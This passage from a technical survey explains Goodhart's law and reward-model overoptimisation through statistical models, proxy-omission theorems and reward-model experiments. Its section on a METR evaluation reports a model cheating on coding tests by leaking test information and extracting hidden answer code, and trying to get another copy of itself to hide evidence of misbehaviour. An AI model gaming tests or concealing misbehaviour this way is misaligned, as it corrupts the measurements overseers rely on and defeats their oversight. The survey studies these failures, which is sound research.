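To correct a high score, the decision maker needs to know how much the latent utilities of the options vary. Statisticians call their distribution, before anyone has seen a score, the prior distribution. Suppose that it is normal with mean zero and variance σ², and that each score adds an independent normal error Z with mean zero and variance τ², so that R = R* + Z. Then the average latent utility of the options with a score of r is

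E[R* | R = r] = r · σ² / (σ² + τ²).

This follows from choosing k so that R* − kR is uncorrelated with R. Their covariance is σ² − k(σ² + τ²), which is zero when k = σ²/(σ² + τ²). Because the two are jointly normal, being uncorrelated makes them independent, so R* − kR averages zero whatever the value of R. The average of R* given R is therefore kR. Multiplying by k is called shrinkage because it moves each score towards the mean. If the prior mean is m instead of zero, k multiplies the score's distance from m.

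With σ² = τ² = 1, half of any score is error on average. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the highest of 100 normal draws lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score among 100 options averages about 3.55. The latent utility of the option with that score averages half as much, about 1.77. An option picked at random has an average utility of 0, and the option with the highest utility averages 2.51. Choosing by the noisy score thus obtains about 71% of the possible gain.

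This shortfall is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this form regressional, after regression to the mean, and distinguish it from three others that can do more damage.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply the formula to reward models. In an appendix they prove it for a normal latent utility with independent normal error, and show that it holds approximately if the error instead stays within a small range. Since k is positive, options with higher scores have higher latent utility on average, so selecting more strictly on the score never lowers average latent utility, though it raises it by less than the score suggests. In their experiments with language models, however, the stand-in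 for latent utility first rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. They conclude that the errors must have had some other distribution, or that a different form of Goodhart's law was at work.

### When some scores are noisier than others

If every score has normal error of the same size, shrinkage multiplies them all by the same k and leaves their order unchanged. The option with the highest score is still the best guess, although its true value is, on average, lower than its score. If the size of the error varies between scores, so does k, and the order can change.

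If latent utility has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, an option that scores 2 with an error standard deviation of 2 has an expected latent utility of 2 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.4. An option that scores 1 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 has twice the expected latent utility, 1 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, despite its lower score.

A hospital faces this problem when it compares a new treatment with an established one. Suppose the true utilities of treatments for a condition have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A new drug averages 0.70 in 4 patients, and an established one averages 0.65 in 400. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard errors are 0.1 and 0.01. Shrinking each average toward 0.60 according to its standard error gives 0.62 for the new drug and about 0.65 for the established one, so the established drug ranks higher. The same problem arises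 with policies that recommend actions doctors rarely took, because their estimated values depend on a few heavily weighted records.

Choosing the highest score favours options about which little is known. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an extreme example. Five actions are each worth $10, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of $2. Five others each lose $20, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate belongs to one of the losing actions about 90% of the time.

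An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for noise from each score. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studies how well this works. In its setup, each of n boxes contains a hidden reward drawn from the same distribution. The decision maker sees one score per box and may open only one box. Each score has a normally distributed error, whose size is known and differs between boxes. The decision maker doesn't know the distribution of rewards. If they did, the best rule would be to open the box with the highest expected reward given its score.

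Earlier researchers had shown that choosing the box with the highest score is not the best rule, and had suggested first subtracting c times the standard deviation of the error from each score. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that both rules can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best one. For the highest-score rule, they construct a case in which about log n of the n boxes are very noisy and the rest have no noise. One of the noisy boxes almost always has the highest score, and its reward is little better than average. A decision maker who ignored the noisy boxes could read the other rewards exactly and get nearly the best reward available.

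The penalty fails because it is proportional to the noise. If c is small, very noisy boxes still get the highest scores. If c is large, the penalty rules out boxes whose slight noise hardly matters. No value of c works when both kinds of box are present. This happens even with well-behaved reward distributions. If the rewards are exponential, the best rule can outperform the best penalty by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n.

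Their alternative is to discard the noisiest boxes. The rule draws a random fraction between 0 and 1, keeps that fraction of the boxes with the lowest noise, and takes the highest score among them. The draw has to be random because the right noise cutoff depends on the unknown distribution. If a fraction c of the boxes has noise below a certain limit, the rule earns on average at least c²/20 of what someone who could see inside every box would earn. With c = 1/2 that is only 1/80, so the theorem gives little idea of how well the rule would do in an ordinary case. But for a given c, the bound does not shrink as the number of boxes grows, and the rule requires only a ranking of the boxes by noise.

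### Light and heavy tails

Even when all options are equally noisy, the highest-scoring one may not be the best choice if the noise isn't normal. In a counterexample from Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, every latent utility is either −1 or 1, and every error is either −10 or 10. A score of 9 can only come from −1 + 10, and a score of −9 only from 1 − 10, so an option that scores −9 is better than one that scores 9.

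When a learner selects very high scores, the outcome depends mostly on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose the latent utility lies between 0 and 1 and an option has a score of 100. The error is then 99 if the utility is 1, and 100 if the utility is 0. The score is strong evidence for the higher utility only if an error of 99 is much more common than an error of 100. The table compares three kinds of error.

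| Distribution of the error | Error of 9 compared with 10 | Error of 99 compared with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 13,000 times as likely | about 10⁴³ times as likely |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 times as likely | 2.7 times as likely |
| Power law, density proportional to x⁻⁴ | 1.5 times as likely | 1.04 times as likely |

With normally distributed error, a higher score is always stronger evidence of high latent utility. With exponential error, the evidence stops getting stronger beyond some point. With power-law error, it eventually gets weaker, and an option with an extremely high score is hardly better than one picked at random.

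In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove theorems about how the proxy score correlates with the latent utility among the highest-scoring options, assuming that the error is independent of the utility. In what they call the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation falls to zero, so selecting for still higher scores is useless; in the strong form, it becomes negative, so selecting further does harm.

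If the latent utility and the error are both normal, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly and the latent utility keeps rising. If the latent utility is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the latent utility reaches a plateau. The plateau is at 0.90 when the error averages 0.1 and at 0.58 when it averages 1, barely above the 0.50 expected from a random choice. These are cases of the weak form.

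The strong form appears when the error follows a power law and the latent utility is bounded. The average latent utility rises at first, then falls back towards the level of a random choice. The strong form can also appear when both follow power laws, depending on which has the heavier tail, meaning which produces extreme values more often. If the latent utility has the heavier tail, an extremely high score nearly always reflects high latent utility, and the correlation approaches 1. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative.

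For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.99 between the score and the latent utility, choosing from less than the top 14% can already be counterproductive, and choosing from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply when the latent utility is bounded. When both quantities follow power laws, the harm can begin at much stricter levels of selection. In one example with very small errors, it starts only when the learner selects about one option in four million.

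In the bounded case, choosing the highest score does no worse than choosing at random, provided the error is independent of the latent utility. This guarantee does not hold without independence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of latent utility, but a heavier tail where latent utility is lower. The highest scores then come from the worst options, and the average latent utility of the selected options falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

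El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate how such errors could arise from a modelling mistake. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen, and its designers underestimate the drift. Across a wide range of algorithms, the designers' measure of satisfaction correlates with actual satisfaction at 0.8. Among 100,000 candidates, the algorithm with the highest measured satisfaction scores 61,099 on that measure but delivers 986 in actual satisfaction, while another candidate would have delivered 56,539. They describe the simulation as suggestive, not as strong evidence about real systems.

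### One score in a thousand

A rare scoring fault can have the same effect as a heavy tail. Suppose the latent utilities are standard normal and every score is exactly right, except that a glitch adds 100 to one score in every 1,000 at random. The learner picks the option with the highest score.

| Number of options | Chance of at least one glitch | Average latent utility of the chosen option | The same without glitches |
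|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 2.5 | 4.4 |

With 10 options, a glitch that inflates a score is unlikely, and the learner almost always finds the best option. With 1,000, at least one score is usually inflated, and the learner then always chooses an option with an inflated score. If only one score is inflated, the choice is effectively random, so the chosen option's latent utility averages zero. The learner does worse with 1,000 options than with 100.

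As the number of options grows further, the latent utility rises again. Among 10,000 options, about ten have inflated scores, and the learner takes the best of those ten. It therefore does as well with 10,000 options as it would with ten options and a glitch-free score. This recovery depends on every glitch being the same size. If glitch sizes followed a power law, the learner would choose the option with the largest glitch, whatever its latent utility. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar rise, fall and second rise in a numerical calculation with errors drawn from a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail, but they warn that the calculation may not be reliable.

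A developer who generates many responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score is in the learner's position. If the reward model greatly overrates one response in a thousand, generating 100 responses does little harm and generating 3,000 removes most of the benefit. (Whether a penalty for departing from earlier behaviour can prevent this also depends on the tails of the error, as a later section explains.)

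### Can Bayes' rule repair the choice?

Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy. The decision maker assigns a prior distribution to the latent utilities, describes how accurate the scores are, and uses Bayes' rule to compute each option's posterior mean, which is its average latent utility given the scores. They then choose the option with the highest posterior mean. Shrinkage is the special case in which all the distributions are normal. Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* introduced the remedy to many people who work on AI safety.

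If the prior and the error model are correct, the remedy removes the curse entirely. A posterior mean is right on average for given scores, and the choice depends only on the scores, so choosing the highest posterior mean introduces no bias. The original scores don't have this property because they are right on average for given latent utilities, which the decision maker doesn't know. The remedy also improves the decision when some scores are noisier than others, as in the example of the new drug.

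It would also solve the glitch example, because someone who knew that one score in a thousand is 100 too high would subtract 100 from every score near 100 and find the best option every time. But if the analyst knows only the error's mean (0.1) and variance (about 10) and assumes that the error is normal, the formula divides every score by about 11. The order doesn't change, so the analyst chooses the same inflated option as before. The formula gives an expected latent utility of about 9 for a score of 100, when the true figure is 0, and about 0.3 for an accurate score of 3.

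Smaller mistakes can also change which option is chosen. In the earlier comparison between a score of 2 with noisy error and a score of 1 with precise error, the precise option had the higher expected utility, 0.8 versus 0.4, under a prior variance of 1. If the analyst believes the prior variance is 4, the expected utilities become 0.94 for the precise option and 1.0 for the noisy one, so the choice reverses. It also reverses if the analyst has the right prior but believes the noisy score's error has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2.

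The scores alone don't show how much of their variance comes from error. If the scores have a variance of 2, the latent utilities and the error could each have a variance of 1, or the utilities could have a variance of 1.9 and the error 0.1. An analyst who knows the error's variance can work out the variance of the utilities. Measuring each option twice helps the analyst estimate the part of the error that changes between measurements, but not the part that repeats, such as a reward model's fixed preference for a certain kind of response.

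In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional form of Goodhart's law. That claim assumed that the prior was objectively correct. The usual weaker assumption, that at least one of the hypotheses considered is true, is also hard to justify when the world is far more complicated than any model of it. Demski argues that averaging several imperfect proxies produces another imperfect proxy, which may withstand more selection but is not guaranteed to hold. The *AISC team report* on soft optimisation and Goodhart's law accepts that ideal beliefs about the goal would avoid the problem as far as the available knowledge allows, but notes that specifying a prior is difficult and updating it is computationally intractable.

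Arbital adds that the danger grows with the size of the search. If an analyst underestimates the noise in a few options out of a million, their scores will still be too high after shrinkage, and one of them is likely to have the highest adjusted score. The correction therefore works least well for the options the learner is most likely to choose.

For ordinary noise of roughly known size, approximate shrinkage is still better than none. With 100 options and equal variances, an analyst who wrongly believes that the prior variance is 2 will expect the winner to be worth 2.36. This is higher than the true value of 1.77, but much closer to it than the raw score of 3.55.

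Demski suggests relying more on calibration, which means comparing past estimates with what happened and adjusting until the estimates are correct on average. This works where there are enough past cases, and he acknowledges that it offers little protection at extreme values that rarely occur. In the glitch example, a developer who checks 100 random options against their latent utility has a 90% chance of finding every score correct. If the developer then takes the highest of 1,000 new scores, there is a 63% chance that that score is 100 too high.

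## When more optimisation lowers the true objective

In most of the last section's examples, selecting very strictly on a faulty score was no worse than choosing at random. A learner that starts from a reasonable policy can do more damage, because each gain on the proxy can reduce latent utility until the result is worse than the starting policy. This can happen even without random noise in the score, if the proxy omits something people care about or gives two things slightly wrong weights, and the learner optimises the proxy far enough.

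### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known adage about measures that become targets came later. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits it to Strathern in 1997, and Gao and colleagues credit it to Hoskin in 1996.

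Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The regressional form, one of four they describe, is the selection of lucky errors covered in the last section. The other three need more than random error.

In the extremal form, optimisation moves the proxy into a range where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose an engineer uses records from ordinary weather to predict storm damage from wind gauge readings. The gauge reads too low above its design limit, so the formula underestimates the damage from the worst storms. The same thing happens with an accurate gauge if the formula is a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve.

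In the causal form, acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the true objective. A company may use a correct map of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but if it builds many close together, they slow the wind and the map is no longer correct. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even if the company understood the original relationship perfectly. Someone can also change the measure directly, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. The heart drugs in the arrhythmia trial may have worked this way, removing the extra beats without treating the underlying disease.

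The adversarial form involves a second party with its own goals. In French-colonial Hanoi, the government paid a bounty for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. According to *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so they could breed.

These categories overlap. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to the blog post that first proposed the four forms, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional form does not seem to be what the original law was about. It adds that the adversarial form is defined by who is acting, while the regressional and extremal forms are defined statistically. The Hanoi rat catchers, for example, also manipulated the measure, which is a causal effect. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the forms often occur together. Their list is more useful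 for finding possible causes of a failure than for sorting failures into separate categories. It does not predict when the latent utility will fall, which requires a model of what the learner is doing.

### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a proxy that includes only some of the things people value. In their model, the state of the world is a list of numbers called attributes, and people want more of each. The attributes draw on a limited resource, so beyond some point more of one means less of another, and each has a minimum value. An agent changes the world step by step to raise a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. It may take any route that eventually raises the proxy as high as possible.

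Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the latent utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so in the model the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy.

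For example, suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the site starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so the squares add up to 100. The algorithm then raises the two attributes in the proxy together and lowers the other two together.

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | Latent utility |
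|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, and the site reaches its best possible state when all four attributes equal 5. After that, every gain in the proxy lowers the latent utility. The final step raises the proxy by 1% and lowers the latent utility by 12%.

This happens because the exchange rate between attributes changes. Near the start, giving up a little diversity frees enough attention for seven times as much revenue. By the third row, giving up the same amount yields only one-seventh as much. The latent utility includes both revenue and diversity, but the proxy omits diversity, so the algorithm trades it away at any rate.

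Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the agent settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the agent could raise the proxy further by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource to increase an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This final state is not always bad, so they look for a condition that guarantees harm. Their condition, which they call compactness, concerns the set of states that respect the resource limit and have a latent utility of at least some level u, ignoring the attributes' lowest possible values. This set must be closed and bounded for every u. Roughly, if the world changes far enough in any direction, the result either breaks the resource limit or has a latent utility below u.

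When the condition holds, some state has the highest proxy reward among those with a latent utility of at least u. From that state, the agent can lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise the proxy reward further. Any state with a higher proxy reward must have a latent utility below u, so the agent eventually falls below u as it keeps raising the proxy.

The argument works for every u, every route the agent takes, and every proxy that omits an attribute, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if compactness fails, the latent utility keeps returning to some fixed level or higher for at least one proxy and one route.

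Compactness is plausible where returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the latent utility gained from using a little more of the resource on it. They show that compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to both utility and resource use, and the amount of resource needed to increase an attribute never becomes negligible.

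### Objections to the condition

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper, argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. Neth's main example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, with a latent utility of x + y. Neither can be negative, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Latent utility is highest, at 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a latent utility of 4.25.

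Whether this counts as harm depends on the starting point. The latent utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if both attributes start at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak a condition to guarantee harm. The theorem guarantees harm only if the omitted attribute can fall low enough, and here beauty cannot fall below zero.

The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function that has a lower bound. For example, 1/(1 + e^(−(x+y))) always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks every state exactly as x + y does, so replacing x + y with it leaves the proxy leading to the same bad choice. Yet compactness fails, because for a low enough u the set of acceptable states contains everything that the resource limit allows, which is unbounded below. A condition that explains the harm should not depend on which numbers we use to represent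 the same ranking.

Neth proposes two alternatives. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every state with the highest possible latent utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lowest value. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted attributes to their lowest values, so under Minimal Balance it never reaches such a state. *Actual Balance* is stronger. It requires that at least one omitted attribute is above its lowest value today, and that losing that attribute completely would leave the world worse than today, whatever happened to the others. Under Actual Balance, maximising the proxy eventually makes the world worse than it is today.

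Actual Balance separates the two cases above. With both attributes starting at 3, the best state without beauty has a latent utility of 4.25, which is worse than the starting value of 6, so the condition holds. With both at 2, the same state is better than the starting value of 4, so the condition fails. Actual Balance depends only on how the states rank, so switching to a bounded utility function doesn't affect whether it holds.

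But maximising a proxy can lower latent utility even when Actual Balance fails, as the website example shows. If diversity fell to zero and the other three attributes rose to 5.77 each, latent utility would be 17.3, which is above the starting value of 16. The same would be true if well-being fell to zero instead, so Actual Balance fails. Maximising the proxy still lowers latent utility to 14.14, because it reduces both diversity and well-being to zero.

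Neth also distinguishes ideal proxy loss, which compares the outcome with the best possible state, as regret does, from actual proxy loss, which compares it with the starting state. When happiness and beauty start at 2, the ideal loss is 2.39 and the actual loss is −0.25, so maximising the proxy is far from ideal but better than doing nothing. Finding and maximising the true utility function would be worthwhile if the effort reduced utility by less than 2.39.

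These results all concern the end point of optimisation. Neth notes that they do not show how quickly the harm occurs, and that optimising a proxy may be beneficial for a long time first. A developer who plans to stop early can therefore conclude from them that a limit is needed, but cannot use them to decide where to set it.

The model also has a remedy, which is to change the proxy during optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the world converges to its best state if people keep switching the proxy to the attributes that currently have the highest and lowest sensitivity, while the agent holds all the others constant. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and how much each one matters, and that people usually adopt a proxy because they cannot do this.

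### Climbing the proxy until the boundary turns the path

Optimising a proxy that includes everything that matters can still lower the true objective if the proxy gives those things the wrong weights. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how this happens when an agent learns from rewards over a sequence of actions.

A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. Value is therefore a linear function of the frequencies, and each reward function has one direction in which value rises fastest. The frequencies an agent can achieve form a bounded region with flat sides and corners, like a polygon in many dimensions.

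Suppose an agent divides its time between task A, task B and doing nothing. An hour on A is worth 1 and an hour on B is worth 2, but the proxy swaps these values. The agent starts by spending 20% of its time on each task. Training then changes the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which adds two minutes of A for every minute of B.

| Stage of training | Time on A | Time on B | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
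|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No idle time left | 60% | 40% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

While the agent has idle time, working more on either task raises both the proxy and the true reward. The proxy ranks the tasks wrongly, which slows the improvement in true reward but does not reverse it. When the idle time runs out, the policy has reached the boundary of the region. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by moving time from B to A, and each hour moved raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1.

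The general argument has the same steps. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90 degrees apart, and the starting policy is inside the region, the first stretch of the path raises the true reward. At the boundary, the path has to turn and follow the boundary in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If that direction points away from the true reward, the true reward starts to fall. The path may turn again at further boundaries, and each turn risks lowering the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues also show that the proxy gained per unit of distance shrinks along the path, which makes harmful turns more likely later in training.

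A small change in the proxy can determine whether the agent ends up on A or B. If the proxy gave 2 for A and 1.9 for B, the agent would still end up spending all its time on A, with a true reward of 1.0. Raising the proxy reward for B to 2.1 would lead the agent to spend all its time on B instead, with a true reward of 2.0.

To find out how common the fall is, the researchers ran tests in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff to avoid, branching trees, and randomly generated environments with up to 512 situations. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended it with the other to make ten proxies at increasing distances from it. They then optimised each proxy at different strengths and recorded whether the true reward at full strength was lower than its earlier peak. This happened in 19.3% of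 the experiments and was less common when the proxy was close to the true reward.

The one-in-five figure is an average over randomly drawn rewards and a chosen range of distances, and it counts every fall in the true reward, however small. People design real proxies deliberately, so we should not expect one in five of them to fail. The experiments do show that the true reward can fall without noise or an unusual environment, though in four out of five, optimising the wrong reward as hard as possible did not lower the true reward from its peak.

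A small error in a proxy can greatly reduce the true reward if the agent can collect the extra proxy reward at every step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a theoretical paper, considers a proxy that gives a little reward for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real one. Suppose reaching the real goal is worth 100 but takes 100 steps each time, for an average of 1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5, a twentieth of the reward for the real goal, for every step spent at the instrumental goal, the agent can average 5 by staying there forever. It then never reaches the real goal, so the true reward is zero.

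### An experiment with a gold reward model

Both explanations predict that the true reward can rise and then fall. Observing this in a language model requires measuring the true reward throughout training, and human ratings for so many responses would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense in a 2022 experiment that has become the standard reference.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses according to which one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model, which served as a proxy for the gold model, and recorded the scores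 from both. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 series.

They optimised in two ways: best-of-n sampling, which keeps the response with the highest proxy reward out of n, and reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to score higher. To measure how far each method had moved from the original language model, the researchers used the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n sampling it follows directly from n:

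KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. This gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the original language model has a gold reward of zero, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d).

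The numbers α and β differ by method and depend on the size of the proxy model and its training data. The α term represents the initial gain, and the β term lowers the curve as d grows. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to 60,000. They warn that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails when d is very close to zero, where it implies an infinite slope.

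The formulas also show how much gold reward is lost by optimising past the peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If it peaked at n = 100, the gold reward would still be 92% of its peak at n = 1,000 and 74% at n = 10,000, and would not fall to zero until about n = 5 million. The curve for reinforcement learning returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence, but training can keep moving the policy further without the large amount of compute that best-of-n sampling would need.

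Larger proxy models raised the peak in gold reward and slowed the fall after it, and more training data generally did the same. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers had expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

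Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same result, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy rewards, the curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues suggest that most of the fall is extremal. In their example, a reward model is trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it against others. The curves also resemble those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but several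 mechanisms can produce a curve that rises and then falls, so we cannot identify the mechanism from the shape alone.

### The gold model is also a proxy

The gold reward model was itself trained on human judgements, and it makes mistakes. The experiment therefore shows how one reward model's score changes when a language model optimises a copy of it, which is only indirect evidence about the quality of the responses.

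The difference could make overoptimisation look milder or more severe in the experiment than it is. If the gold model and its copies overrate the same kind of bad response, the gold reward will keep rising after people would have noticed a decline. If the gold model underrates some unusual but good responses, its score may fall when people would see no problem. Gao and colleagues mention the likely correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real settings.

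They describe a related gap as the main limitation of the work. Human raters sometimes choose what only appears to match their intention. In an earlier experiment, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so. A gold model trained on such ratings would also reward the appearance, so the gold curve would not show the problem.

The result has other limits. The main experiments used one set of prompts and mostly default training settings, although the researchers saw visually similar curves in a second task, answering questions with the help of web pages. The language models were also small and unsophisticated by 2026 standards. Gao and colleagues did not expect them to be capable of adversarial strategies, and warned that the fitted curves might not fit models that were. The experiment is good evidence that a learned proxy can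 be optimised too far, but its values of α and β should not be used to predict where a current model's true reward will peak.

### Can a developer find the peak in advance?

The position paper *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) starts from the premises that developers cannot express everything they want in a formal objective and that training never produces a model that satisfies its objective perfectly. It argues that we cannot tell the resulting gaps apart from the kind that becomes harmful under strong optimisation. It concludes that developers of general-purpose AI should accept a limit on optimisation, because going past the point where the gaps become harmful could lead to an irreversible loss of control.

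In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to d before and after the gold reward peaked, so a developer who saw only the proxy would have had no sign of the peak. The earlier example of two hospitals with identical records illustrates the same difficulty.

With some outside information, however, the problem is less hopeless. Gao and colleagues could fit their curves because they had gold scores, and a developer who collects reliable human ratings during training might detect a decline in the same way. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a known limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward is enough to calculate a safe stopping point. (A later section examines what that safety costs.)

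Maier and colleagues also say that severe harm is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, which is harder to support. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, and that some errors make further optimisation useless but not harmful. In Karwowski and colleagues' environments, most proxies caused no fall in the true objective. Those environments are far simpler than the real world, so the results do not show that general-purpose systems are safe, but Maier and colleagues offer no experiments showing that they are unsafe.

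### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far an exploited score can drift from what it is supposed to measure (METR, 2026). METR, which tests the capabilities of AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test contained more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

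The model often passed a task without solving it in the intended way. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass later. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR counts such behaviour as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

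METR's standard method is to count these attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times as long. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks.

In this report's terms, the proxy reward is whether the model's submission passes, and the latent utility is whether the model can do the work. The error is policy-dependent because it appears only when the model exploits the test instead of solving the task as intended. Counting every such attempt as a failure may not correct the error, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark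 scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

METR's result shows that a current model can find and use faults in a scoring system, which Gao and colleagues did not expect from the models they studied in 2022. Unlike their curves, the result cannot show that more optimisation lowered the true objective, because METR tested a finished model and did not vary how strongly OpenAI had optimised it. METR also notes that the prompts and exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

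METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of that review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that so much open misbehaviour was detected, because this suggests that more serious problems would also have been found. It would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR says that a conventional pre-release test cannot show whether a model has improved or has only become better at hiding misbehaviour, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

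## Learning from a guaranteed lower reward

Two hospitals with identical records can need different policies, as an earlier example showed, because a hospital cannot tell from its records how far the score exceeds the latent utility. A hospital rarely knows the exact error, but it may know a limit on it. Ishikawa and Tamano developed PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning (PROWL) to learn from such a limit. PROWL replaces each recorded score with the lowest latent utility the limit allows, then learns a rule from the lowered scores by weighted classification, as OWL does.

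### Certificates and certified rewards

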